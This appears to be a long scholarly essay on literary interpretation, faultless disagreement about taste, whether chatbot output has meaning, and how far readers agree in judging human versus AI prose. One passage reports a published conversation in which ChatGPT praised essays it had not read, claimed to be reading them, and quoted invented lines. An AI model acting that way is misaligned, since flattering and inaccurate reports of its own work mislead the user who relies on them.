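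The example shows how easily a critic can find support for a conclusion already reached. But Raine didn't create all of her evidence herself. Readers can check a claim about how Blake always used "forest" against everything else he wrote, and a single innocent forest would count against it. Raine could have argued that the forest was less innocent than it seemed, but she would have needed reasons for that too.

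Fish agreed with the critic Wayne Booth that readers are right to reject some interpretations, but he thought the limits came from the methods critics currently accept, not from the text. Nobody, for instance, would accept a reading of Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily" in which the figures in a doorway are Eskimos. But if a letter were discovered in which Faulkner confessed that he had always believed himself an Eskimo changeling, Fish argued, critics would soon find Eskimo meanings throughout his work. Fish also invented a reading of "The Tyger" in which the speaker has eaten forbidden tiger meat and laments that it is now burning through the forests of the intestines.

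These jokes have a serious purpose, because the limits on acceptable interpretation change. Wimsatt and Beardsley had persuaded a generation of critics that it was a fallacy to judge a poem by its effect on readers. By the time Fish wrote, scholars who studied readers' responses had their own newsletter and sessions at the profession's main conference.

However, the imaginary letter helps his opponents more than he allows. Critics would ask whether Faulkner had written it. If it turned out to be a forgery, they would say the new readings were based on a mistake, not just that fashions had changed again.

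### When a whole group is wrong

If methods of reading are public, individual readers can't make a text mean whatever they like, but a whole class could still be wrong together. A review of Fish's book in The New York Review of Books explains how this could happen even if Fish is right about communities. A critic can learn from a method what kind of evidence to look for, such as changes of voice in Milton's "Lycidas", but not where the voice changes or whether it does.

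In Fish's blackboard example, one of the poetry students counted letters and found that the most prominent in the poem were S, O and N. In the names as Fish wrote them, O, N, A and E each occur four times, and S only three. If "prominent" meant "frequent", the student was wrong, although Fish reports that the finding surprised nobody.

Fish's answer to this sort of objection is that letters aren't raw facts either, because people have to learn to see marks on a board as letters. That is true, but people who have learned to count still can't choose the total. Fish also held that no agreement among critics is final. On his account, a community can come to see its earlier agreement as a mistake, but only from a new point of view, never by comparing the old view with uninterpreted facts.

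Fish's statements about being right changed over the years, at least in tone. In a sequel to *Interpreting the Variorum*, Fish (1976) wrote that his approach relieved him of "the obligation to be right" and required only that he be interesting. In the interview with Parker, he said that members of a community can call things right or wrong, and in most cases have to. But they have no standard that holds for every community and could settle disputes between communities.

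That reply works for the letter count, because the class's own way of counting was enough to expose the mistake. It is less satisfying when the complaint is about a community's rules. Fish told Parker that scientists exclude intelligent design because of the rules they now accept, and that those rules could change. If they did, intelligent design might count as science, but that wouldn't affect whether species share ancestors. Blake's tiger is a harder case for Fish's critics. If every careful reader of Blake, now and in the future, agreed that the tiger was evil, it is hard to say what could make them all wrong. An intentionalist like Hirsch would answer that they would be wrong if Blake had meant something else.

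### Disagreement without a mistake

Fish took it for granted that Raine and Hirsch couldn't both be right. Some philosophers think that in disputes about taste, two people can contradict each other without either being wrong. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), gives two conditions for this:

1. One person believes something, and another believes that it is not so.
2. Neither of them has made a mistake.

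He thinks most people believe such disputes happen, for example about whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, agrees that the idea is common but cites research suggesting that many people lean toward treating taste as objective.

A short argument seems to prove that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose two people disagree about *p*. If *p* is true, the person who denies it believes something untrue. If *p* is not true, the person who affirms it believes something untrue. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. Defenders of faultless disagreement have to reject a step in this argument, while those who accept the argument have to explain why some disputes look faultless.

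Suppose Nora and Sam have both read two poems carefully. Poem A describes a frozen pond in eight lines, without a spare word. Poem B is a ballad that tells the story of a shipwreck in two hundred lines. Nora values compression and says that A is better than B. Sam values narrative and says that B is better, and so denies what Nora said. The table shows how three theories describe their dispute.

| Theory | What Nora claims | What Sam claims | Who is mistaken |
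|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | A is better by a standard that prizes compression | B is better by a standard that prizes narrative | Nobody |
| Relativism | A is better, which is true by her standard and false by his | B is better, which is true by his standard and false by hers | Nobody, if each uses their own standard |
| Realism | A is better | B is better | At least one of them |

Contextualists hold that a judgment of quality implicitly refers to a standard, and is simply true or false once someone specifies that standard. This explains how Nora and Sam could both be right. But then they no longer seem to disagree, since Sam can accept everything Nora has said and keep his own opinion.

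Kölbel adds a problem about changing one's mind. If Nora comes to love ballads and decides that B is the better poem, she will probably say that she used to be wrong. On the contextualist view, she would be mistaken to say this, because her old opinion was about her old standard and was therefore true.

Dan López de Sa's proposed repair, which Palmira examines in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, is that people who argue about taste presuppose that they share a standard. Nora and Sam would then disagree in what they presuppose, though not in what they say. This is plausible for many conversations between friends, but people also disagree when they know their tastes differ, or when they never meet. Fifty years after Nora's death, Sam might find her opinion in a letter and still think she was wrong about the ballad.

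Relativists still hold that Nora and Sam contradict each other. In their view, the two are discussing a single claim, that A is better than B, which is true relative to one standard and false relative to another. Kölbel compares this to how some philosophers treat tense, where "the shop is open" is one claim that is true at noon and false at midnight. He then revises the rule about mistakes so that a person makes one by believing what isn't true from their own perspective. By that rule, neither Nora nor Sam has made a mistake, though they still could, for example by misremembering a poem.

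John MacFarlane developed the most influential recent version of relativism. As Wright describes it, the truth of a judgment depends on the standard of whoever is assessing it. This handles Nora's change of mind well, because she now assesses her old opinion by her new standard and can call it false. However, Wright objects that this view doesn't make the dispute faultless, because Nora still judges Sam's opinion wrong by her standard, and he judges hers wrong by his.

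If truth depends instead on the standard of the person who made the judgment, both opinions are true. But then, Wright argues, the two people don't disagree, just as someone in New York who finds the weather hot doesn't disagree with someone in Scotland who finds it cool. These objections are weaker against MacFarlane than against Kölbel because, as Palmira notes, MacFarlane doesn't rely on faultless disagreement to support his theory.

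A relativist also has to explain why a disagreement matters if both people are right. If two diners disagree about the tip, they have a reason to check their arithmetic. *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement, in which neither side is mistaken, never gives either side this kind of reason to reconsider. The philosopher Huw Price, whose argument Kölbel discusses, thought that people who didn't treat disagreement as a sign of error would have little motive to discuss anything and would learn less from one another. Kölbel replies that it makes sense to treat disagreement as a sign of error on some subjects, such as the number of chairs in a room, but not on others, such as whether sardines are tasty.

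Disagreements about art can also have practical stakes. *Disputing Taste* considers the possibility that people argue about art to align with others who share their preferences, an idea that suits relativism. Nora and Sam might be editing an anthology with room for one more poem. They would have to agree on a choice even if neither was mistaken about which poem was better.

Realists avoid these difficulties by accepting that at least one side in such a dispute is wrong, but they must explain why some disputes are never resolved. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends the view that one side may believe something false even though both have followed the rules for forming beliefs. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) also argues that realism is compatible with the kind of faultlessness found in disputes about taste.

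Baker objects that people can be wrong about anything without being at fault. One person might have good reason to think a pint of milk costs 50p, and another to think it costs 60p. If this is what faultlessness means, taste isn't special. The milk dispute can also be settled by checking the price at the shop, whereas Nora and Sam still disagree after reading the poems.

A realist could say that the poems are on a par in Chang's sense, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Nora and Sam would then both be wrong, because each insists on a ranking that doesn't exist, and this would explain why more reading never settles the matter.

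### Claims that are neither true nor false

Relativists still have to answer Baker's point about people who rank "Three Blind Mice" above Beethoven's Fifth. They could say a person's standard is what their taste would become after some refinement. Baker doubts this helps. If refinement only means spending more time with the music, someone may still prefer the nursery rhyme. If it means acquiring taste that is better by a measure that applies to everyone, the relativist has nearly admitted an objective standard.

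Baker's own theory, Humean absolutism, makes truth depend on ideal critics like those Hume described:

- A claim about the value of a work is true if every ideal critic with an opinion on it accepts it.
- It is false if every ideal critic with an opinion on it rejects it.
- If ideal critics disagree, it is neither true nor false.

Baker also changes the rule about mistakes, so that a person is mistaken about a work's value when no ideal critic shares their opinion. If some ideal critics would prefer the frozen pond and others the shipwreck, neither Nora nor Sam has made a mistake, although neither has said anything true. Someone who preferred "Three Blind Mice" to Beethoven's Fifth would be mistaken, because no ideal critic would share that preference.

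These verdicts are sensible, but under this theory Nora has to admit that her opinion isn't true once she learns that ideal critics disagree. It is then not obvious why she should keep it. Baker answers that she has learned only that the opinion is optional. He concedes that she and Sam may then have no rational grounds for arguing about it. He defends Humean absolutism as a coherent option but does not try to prove it correct.

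The theory also makes truth fragile, because a single dissenting critic is enough to remove it. Suppose that twenty ideal critics each had a 95% chance of accepting a claim, independently of one another. The chance that all twenty would accept it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So unless ideal critics are very alike, few interesting claims about art will be true or false. Making the critics more alike would make more such claims true or false, but leave less room for the differences of temperament that Hume called innocent.

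### Good by a stated standard

Nora and Sam can settle part of their dispute without choosing among these theories. Both can accept that A is better than B by the standard of compression. Since the standard is part of the claim, the claim is true or false for everyone, including people who dislike short poems. It could turn out to be false. Nora might have overlooked that three of the eight lines repeat the same image, and Sam could point this out even though he doesn't care about compression.

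The philosopher J. L. Austin asked whether it is true that France is hexagonal. He thought the description might be good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and concluded that it was rough, and neither true nor false. According to Jahn (1999), in *Stanley Fish and the Constructivist Basis of Postclassical Narratology*, Fish drew the broader lesson that a sentence is true or false only in some set of circumstances. On either view, "France is close enough to a hexagon for this general's purposes" can be plainly true, though it is false if the general's plans depend on the exact line of the coast.

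A statement can still be right or wrong when its truth depends on a standard, but the dispute moves to which standard to use, and that dispute can be just as serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* gives the example "It is wrong to sell people as slaves." A relativist can call this true relative to the United Nations' code of human rights and false relative to the moral code of ancient Greece. A historian could accept both claims and still not know, from them alone, whether to condemn slavery.

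The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument by Jussi Suikkanen about whether it would be right to push one man to his death to save five others. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, think it would be right, while Kantians, who think there are things one may not do to a person even for a good result, think it would be wrong. Each side knows what the other's theory implies, so they agree that pushing him is right according to utilitarianism and wrong according to Kantianism, but they still disagree about whether to push him.

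Stating the standard behind a verdict is useful. If a curator tells a model that a museum label is too hard for eight-year-olds, the model can fix the problem in the next draft, and the curator can check the result with children of that age. Telling the model only that the label is bad gives it much less to work with. But a verdict is only as definite as its standard. Two people who both value compression in poetry could still rank a pair of short poems differently, because that standard doesn't specify how much clarity a poet may give up to save a line.

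### Choosing a standard

A request can settle the standard, as when a label has to suit eight-year-olds. Without a request, the genre of the work can help identify one. *Disputing Taste* favors the view that arguments about art help people fit their language and concepts to genres, and takes this as support for contextualism. Compression is a reasonable standard for a haiku but a poor one for a ballad, which needs time to tell its story. Genre helps less in comparing A with B, because they belong to different genres and each is a good example of its own.

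A judge's other opinions can also count against a standard. If Nora says that compression matters most but ranks Byron's *Don Juan*, which is thousands of lines long and full of digressions, above every short poem she knows, she has a reason to revise either the standard or the ranking. Sam can make this criticism without sharing her taste. But consistency isn't enough to justify a standard, since someone could consistently rank poems by how rarely they use the letter *e*.

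Fish would look to the community for a standard's authority. He told Parker that convention has made some standards so secure that people treat them as objective, and that these standards work quite well. This explains why a standard has authority for people who already accept it, but it gives outsiders no reason to adopt the standard and doesn't help when two communities disagree.

People can at least find out what a community's standard implies. Ted Underwood, who studies literary history with computers, recommends training models on the judgments of particular groups of readers. A researcher can then test whether the predictions of models trained on different groups match. A model trained on the judgments of Nora's friends might predict fairly well what they would think of a new poem, but the prediction wouldn't show whether anyone should care what they think.

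In practice, people choosing a standard only need to trace their reasons back to something they share, even though every reason seems to rely on some further standard. Nora and Sam may disagree about compression but agree that their anthology is for people who have never enjoyed poetry. They can then give both poems to some of those people and see which one the readers finish or ask to hear again. Two editors who shared no purpose might have nothing neutral to appeal to, as Fish thought. But they could hardly know this before arguing for a while, since people often discover what they agree about by trying to persuade each other.

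## Whether text without an author has a meaning to judge

Nora and Sam could argue about which poem was better because both poems meant something. Some critics and philosophers deny that a chatbot's output means anything. If they are right, a generated essay about Wordsworth has no content that could be right or wrong about him, and a judge who marks it down for a mistake is treating something that only resembles language as language.

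### Wordsworth in the sand

The best-known argument for this view comes from "Against Theory" (1982), in which the American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine a walker on a beach finding the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" in the sand. As the walker reads it, a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza.

As Siraganian recounts in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, Knapp and Michaels think the walker can explain this in only two ways. Perhaps some agent meant to write the poem, even if that agent is the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost. Otherwise, erosion happened to leave marks of this shape. A walker who settles on erosion no longer has any words to interpret, only "accidental likenesses of language". The argument runs roughly like this:

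1. Marks that look like words either express what some agent meant or come from a process in which nobody meant anything.
2. If nobody meant anything, the marks only resemble words.
3. Marks that only resemble words have no meaning.
4. So a text has a meaning only if an agent meant something by it, and its meaning is simply what that agent meant.

Hirsch thought interpreters should choose the author's meaning as their standard. Knapp and Michaels think there is no choice to make, because a text's meaning and its author's intended meaning are the same thing. They conclude that whether computers can speak depends on whether they can have intentions, since "there is no such thing as intentionless language".

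The second half of step 4 doesn't follow from the rest. Even if marks need an author to count as words, they could still mean something the author didn't intend, as when a typing error turns "now" into "not".

Critics dispute step 2. Toril Moi objects that the walker recognizes the words immediately, and asks whether turning them back into marks would take "a willed forgetting". Siraganian replies that by reading the lines at all, Moi has already treated them as intentional. But this reply assumes that reading something means attributing it to someone, which Moi doubts.

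Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, argues that appealing to intention is difficult even when a text has an author. A student writing an essay mostly intends to complete the assignment and get a decent grade. The best available reading of the essay may be a teacher's observation that it combines half-learned academic phrases with high school commonplaces, but the student wouldn't recognize this as what they intended. Katz thinks Knapp and Michaels could account for this by defining intention very broadly, for example as an intention to write something for a reader. An intention that general doesn't help anyone decide what a particular sentence means.

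### From waves to bots

Siraganian applies the argument to a legal proposal. In *Robotica* (2018), Ronald Collins and David Skover argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech should cover computer output, including search results and voice assistants' answers. They drew on literary critics of the 1970s, including Fish, who located meaning in the reader. On their view, a phone's message is meaningful if the phone's owner finds it meaningful, even though the phone intends nothing.

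Siraganian answers that output can be useful, like any other product, without being language. She imagines Apple's assistant Siri replying to every question with the same conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping elites. By Collins and Skover's reasoning, the law should protect those replies as speech if the average person found them valuable. She can also cite Fish against Collins and Skover, because he had changed his position by 2005. He described a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it, and argued that people will stop believing the marks are a word once they learn that erosion made them.

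Her legal conclusion is easier to accept than her claim about language. A court could refuse to protect Siri's replies because nobody is speaking, and still agree that they are English sentences. The example is alarming only because the sentence has its usual meaning and is false. Erosion is also a poor analogy for a chatbot. Hikers who learn that erosion made the marks on a rock can reasonably ignore them, but someone who learns that a chatbot produced "these mushrooms are poisonous" should still check before eating the mushrooms.

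### Learning from form alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) reached a similar conclusion by looking at how language models learn. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) summarize the argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a model that learns only from text has access only to the form of language, meaning the words and their order. It has had no contact with the things that words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them or work out what people intend. Similarly, someone who had memorized which Icelandic words tend to follow which might complete a sentence about a horse without knowing that it was about a horse.

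This argument is weaker against recent models, which don't learn only by predicting text. In *polly wants a better argument*, the blogger segyges points out that Bender and Koller allowed for "partial grounding", and argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can provide it. For example, a reward for code that passes its tests connects the code to what it makes a computer do. It is less clear what such a reward could teach a model about grief.

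Hattiangadi and Schoubye have their own argument, which doesn't depend on contact with the world. They hold that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In their example, a woman named Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that the stuck object is a flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Most people would still call her statement false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about.

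They conclude that when a chatbot outputs the same sentence, there is no fact about which bat it concerns. They say readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as readers might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out the words. They think the pretense is often worthwhile, since people can learn true things from it.

Part of their case is that a model represents the letters of "bat" with the same numbers whichever bat is meant. This is true of the numbers that enter the model, but self-attention then adjusts them to the surrounding words, as it did with "light" in the sentence about the suitcase. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites research suggesting that language models generally distinguish the senses of a word.

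### Words that keep their public meaning

Many philosophers who reject these arguments deny that a word needs a new intention behind it every time it appears. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false, but she has still said something about Peano because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models get names in the same way, since the models' training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

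Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's observation that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Kripke is right, but the aardvark's owner broke with ordinary usage, which a model that outputs "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" has not done.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) don't appeal to intentions. They propose that a system's word can refer to the main source of the information that the system received about it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, under this rule, a message telling a man called Muhammad his credit score would be about a famous boxer if the boxer dominated the training data. This is a good objection to the rule as stated, but a weaker one to the general idea of public meaning, because anyone who sees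 the account number on the message knows whose score it is.

Stone and Stojnić think meaning is "a low bar" that chatbots clear without having minds. They agree with Knapp and Michaels that marks left on a beach by a wave are not words, because no process connected with English produced them. A model's output is different because the model selects from patterns it learned from people's use of words. The beach example leaves out this difference, so one can agree that the marks in the sand are not words and still think that a chatbot's output is made of words.

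Slips of the tongue support them. Suppose a contestant in a trivia game means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats". The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false, even though the contestant didn't intend to say anything about rats. Sita's case shows at most that an intention can determine which of two words that sound alike is meant. It doesn't show that a word needs an intention to have its ordinary meaning.

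Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but mean something different. A model trained on that community's writing would be identical to one trained on ours, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But if meaning is public, one would expect this, just as the same printed page would mean different things in the two communities.

Public meaning leaves some things unsettled. One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples reads, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If those sentences open a generated story, there may be no answer to who is wearing the glasses or whose they are. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle more of these cases than people think, even for human speakers. If they are wrong about this one, the passage is ambiguous but not meaningless, because Sita saw Maya on every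 reading.

### A false date in a biography

Suppose a generated biography contains the sentence "William Wordsworth was born in Cockermouth in 1780." He was born there in 1770.

It is hard to tell whether the model asserted anything. People who assert something vouch for it, and others can ask them for their reasons or accuse them of lying. Perhaps no language model can vouch for anything. It is much easier to tell whether the sentence is true, since readers can check it in any good reference work. Stone and Stojnić explicitly set aside whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean.

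Even those who think the output is meaningless need some way to describe the error. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call such outputs "false, on their most natural interpretation". An editor who accepts that wording will correct Wordsworth's birth year in a generated biography from 1780 to 1770, and so will an editor who thinks the model made a claim. The two views differ on who can be blamed. If the model asserted nothing, it didn't lie, but a publisher who prints the uncorrected biography does assert that Wordsworth was born in 1780.

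For other sentences, it matters more whether there is a speaker. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. Later it insisted it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written.

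The quotations were false whether or not anyone asserted them. "Stunning" is harder to judge, because people normally use it to express their own taste. Contextualists hold that such praise is true or false only relative to a standard, and here there may have been no taste to supply one. If so, the praise was neither true nor false, though Guinzburg still had good reason to complain about it. She could have got an answer that was easier to check by naming a standard herself, for example by asking which essay was most like the books the agent already represented.

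### Whether the models vindicate older theories

In June 2023 the journal Critical Inquiry returned to Knapp and Michaels's essay in *Again Theory*, an online forum on language and intention. Contributors included Lisa Siraganian and Hannes Bajohr, who wrote "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach".

In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Underwood (2023) thinks the success of language models supports theories that treat meaning as collective. Barthes had described writing as a blend of earlier writings, none of them original, and the French philosopher Michel Foucault had treated the unified speaking subject as an illusion. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly thought of intelligence as belonging to individual minds, but the models that succeeded imitate large collections of writing.

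A program can reproduce much of the form of good prose from other people's sentences, which suggests that much of that form is collective. This leaves open whether the meaning is collective too. Knapp and Michaels could accept everything Underwood reports about the models and reply that their outputs are still only likenesses of language, though very good ones. Bunz's *on the calculation of meaning or doing words without things* (2026) also compares the models with literary theory, but concludes that what they calculate differs fundamentally from human meaning, even where the two look alike.

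Underwood adds a qualification that partly restores the author. GPT-3, an earlier model, only continued the text it was given. To turn it into ChatGPT, developers had to train it to distinguish its own words from the user's and to treat a prompt as an instruction. Underwood writes that if authors were as dead as Barthes claimed, predicting the next word would have been enough. In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, Perlow thinks that seeing a mind in a machine's text is a lesser mistake than imagining that our own selves have nothing to do with the mechanical side of language.

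### Whose intention could count

Public meaning is enough to check a date, but a poem often leaves open questions that its words don't answer. Hirsch chose between two readings of Wordsworth by asking what Wordsworth probably believed. Suppose a user named Ines asks for "a four-line poem about my father, who repaired clocks", and the model returns this:

> He set each clock a little fast
> so none of us would miss the train.
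> The house is quiet now at last.
> I wind them, and they're wrong again.

There are no letters or earlier poems that Ines could consult to decide whether "at last" expresses relief or grief. She could ask the model, but the answer would be another generated text, which might be no better founded than the first. When Guinzburg asked ChatGPT why it had missed details in her essays, the reply was that it could usually read one website but not another, but it had not read the essays on either.

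Intentionalists might appeal to the intentions of Ines, who asked for the poem. Her request settles that "he" is her father. It doesn't settle what "at last" means, because she had no intention about words she hadn't thought of. If she reads the poem at his funeral, she will mean something by it, just as a mourner can mean something by reading Wordsworth aloud. But that meaning comes from her use of the poem, and someone else who received the same four lines could read them at a retirement party.

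The more detailed a request is, the better the claim of the person who wrote it to have decided what the output means. If Ines had asked for a mock-serious attack on people who own clocks, in the manner of Defoe, the result would be satire because she wanted satire. A reader who missed the joke would be wrong in the same way as Defoe's first readers, and could find this out by asking Ines what she wanted.

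The developer is a worse candidate. Stone and Stojnić accept that designers can give meaning to some automatic texts, such as a bank's form letter or a railway station sign, because the designers decided what those texts should convey. Nobody at an AI company decided that this poem should contain the words "at last". Developers' intentions can explain general features of their models' output, as Google's did when Gemini varied the people in its pictures, but they rarely explain a particular phrase.

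A text's meaning might instead depend on its reader. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) notes that readers of any text imagine a mind behind it, although they can't check their understanding as they could in conversation. Some intentionalists hold that a work means what an ideal reader would take its author to have meant. This version of intentionalism suits generated text best because it doesn't need a real author. It also rules out some readings, since nobody who wrote "a little fast" could sensibly have meant that the father's clocks made everyone late.

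Imagining an author can't settle every question about the poem's meaning, though. One careful reader might picture a grieving daughter and another a daughter who always hated the ticking, and both would fit the poem. A newly discovered letter could still favor one reading of a Wordsworth poem, but this poem has no author who could have left one, so even an intentionalist has reason to be a pluralist about it.

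Hullman and colleagues call looking for an author of generated media "a power move", an attempt to decide which interpretation is definitive. That criticism may be fair when a company claims to know what its model's pictures mean, but it seems less fair to Ines, who only wants to know whether the poem will upset her mother.

### Output as evidence of how it was made

People can also read generated work as evidence of the conditions that produced it, whatever anyone intended, just as they can with Warhol's soup cans. Hullman and colleagues describe how the image generator DALL-E 2 gave Native Americans, samurai and African warriors the same wide grins, which a critic took as a sign that American-influenced pictures dominated the system's sources. They also report that ChatGPT altered biographies to make them sound more typical, for instance by replacing a community college with a more prestigious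 university. The name of the university is false, but the direction of the error may reveal something about the training data.

A single output is weak evidence of this kind. If Ines's poem ends in a quiet house, that could be chance. If someone requested a hundred poems about fathers and eighty ended in a quiet house, the pattern would need an explanation.

Hullman and colleagues warn that the explanation may be hard to find, a problem they call "a conundrum of causal inference". People can read a work as a symptom of almost anything that contributed to it, or as an expression of something universally human. The quiet houses might come from the poems in the training data, or from the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers. They might also reflect the fact that many people write about their fathers only after losing them.

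Hullman and colleagues think that even a careful experiment can't rule out a cause as vague as "general intelligence" unless someone first defines it. Narrower explanations are easier to test. For example, Ines wrote that her father "repaired" clocks, and the past tense may have suggested that he was dead. Someone could repeat the request many times with "repairs" instead and count the quiet houses again. If there were just as many, the tense was probably not the reason.

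## How far qualified judges agree

Suppose Ines shows ten strangers her poem about the clocks alongside a second version, and nine of them prefer the first. They probably share some standard, even if none of them could state it, because ten people with unrelated standards would rarely agree so closely. If they split five to five, they may be judging by different standards. Hume relied on this kind of evidence when he made the joint verdict of true judges the standard of taste.

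A split can also have more mundane causes. Some of the ten may have skimmed, and others may have taken "better" to mean "better for a funeral". Asking them again a month later would help, because people with a settled preference should mostly repeat their answer, while those who guessed will often change it. It is harder to explain disagreement when a study asks each judge only once.

### Agreement beyond chance

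Two people who choose between poems by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Researchers therefore usually correct inter-rater agreement, which is how often judges give the same verdict, for chance. The best-known correction is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 70 of 100 pairs of poems, and chance would give 50, then

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

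A kappa score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A version named after Joseph Fleiss is used for panels of more than two judges.

Kappa can be low even when judges nearly always give the same verdict. Suppose two editors each accept 95 of 100 stories, and their decisions match on 92. Because both accept almost everything, they would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. The low value reflects how little their rejections overlapped, since each editor turned down five stories but they had only one of these in common.

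### Trained readers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared readers with and without literary training. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave the same instructions to three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. For some pairs they chose the better-written passage, and for others the one closer to the author's style. Three of the writers and about twenty general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

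In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage and how far its members agreed.

| Readers and question | AI chosen, prompted models | Kappa | AI chosen, fine-tuned models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Trained, style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
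| General, quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| General, style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted models come from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. If *p* is the share of choices that went to AI, the ratio is (*p* / (1 − *p*))². The trained readers' ratio for the quality of prompted text was 0.13, which means they chose the human passage about 73% of the time, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe it as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing.

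When the models were only prompted, trained readers favored the human passages on quality, while general readers favored the AI ones by a smaller but statistically significant margin. After fine-tuning, both groups favored the AI passages. All three models date from 2024, so neither result shows how readers would judge current models.

The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Two trained readers who saw the same prompted pair chose the same passage as better written about 77% of the time, compared with about 55% for two general readers. Both percentages are estimates calculated from the kappas.

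A group can lean strongly one way while its members agree very little about particular texts. General readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage as better written 70% of the time, but they hardly agreed on which pairs were the exceptions (kappa 0.12). Trained readers chose the fine-tuned passages only 58% of the time but agreed much more about individual pairs (kappa 0.67), so most pairs must have had a clear winner for them, sometimes the human passage and sometimes the model's. A percentage doesn't show how far readers agreed on each pair, which limits what anyone can learn from a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, where more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI text.

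Trained readers may agree more because they notice more. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through software that detects AI writing. The more likely the software rated a prompted passage to be AI-written, the less often trained readers chose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers showed no such aversion. A phrase that seems fresh to one reader may seem tired to someone who has seen it in many classmates' drafts. After the models were fine-tuned, the software flagged 3% of the AI passages instead of 97%, and the trained readers' aversion mostly disappeared.

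Training can also produce agreement without making anyone's verdict more correct. The 28 trained readers came from similar programs, and they had written all the human passages in the study. Perhaps they agree because teachers and classmates taught them the same conventions, as Fish would expect. A follower of Hume could answer that the same classes gave them practice and a wide basis for comparison, which are marks of a good judge. Kappa would be the same in either case. A better test would add readers trained in another country, or in a tradition that prizes ornate prose, because a shared syllabus couldn't explain any agreement between them and the Americans.

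### One judge and the average of many

People who disagree individually can still produce a very stable average. The reliability of a judge's ratings is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the texts, and not from the judge's own quirks or mood. If one judge has reliability *r*, the average of *k* such judges has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 25 judges whose individual reliability is 0.1, this gives 2.5 / 3.4, or about 0.74. A second panel of 25 similar judges would therefore rank the texts in much the same order, although any two members of either panel would barely agree.

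*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a study of criteria that models cannot convey to one another, includes an example among the published figures it collects on human agreement. In one experiment, 66 people rated how sarcastic a synthetic voice sounded. The reliability of a single listener's ratings was 0.15, and that of the average rating was 0.92, as the formula predicts. Someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly think that people hear sarcasm alike.

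By the same arithmetic, nineteen general readers are together almost as reliable as three trained readers, even though they disagree more among themselves. This treats kappa as the reliability of one judge, which is roughly right for choices between two options. On the quality of prompted text, the three trained readers have a joint reliability of 0.68. Nineteen general readers, the number who saw each of those pairs, have a joint reliability of 0.62.

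The opposite verdicts are better evidence than the low kappa that the general readers had a different standard and were not just less careful. If they had applied the trained readers' standard carelessly, their choices should still have leaned toward the human passages, only less strongly. Instead they leaned the other way, which carelessness alone wouldn't normally cause.

The average judgment of a large panel is a good guide to what another large panel will prefer, but not to what one person will. A publisher choosing between two passages for a mass-market anthology may need only the average, but Ines wants to know whether her mother will like the poem.

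### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

Jiang and colleagues sorted chatbot queries into open-ended and closed-ended ones and called the open-ended set Infinity-Chat. They collected 31,250 human judgments on answers to 50 of its queries, made up of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. For each query, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from one to five, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers.

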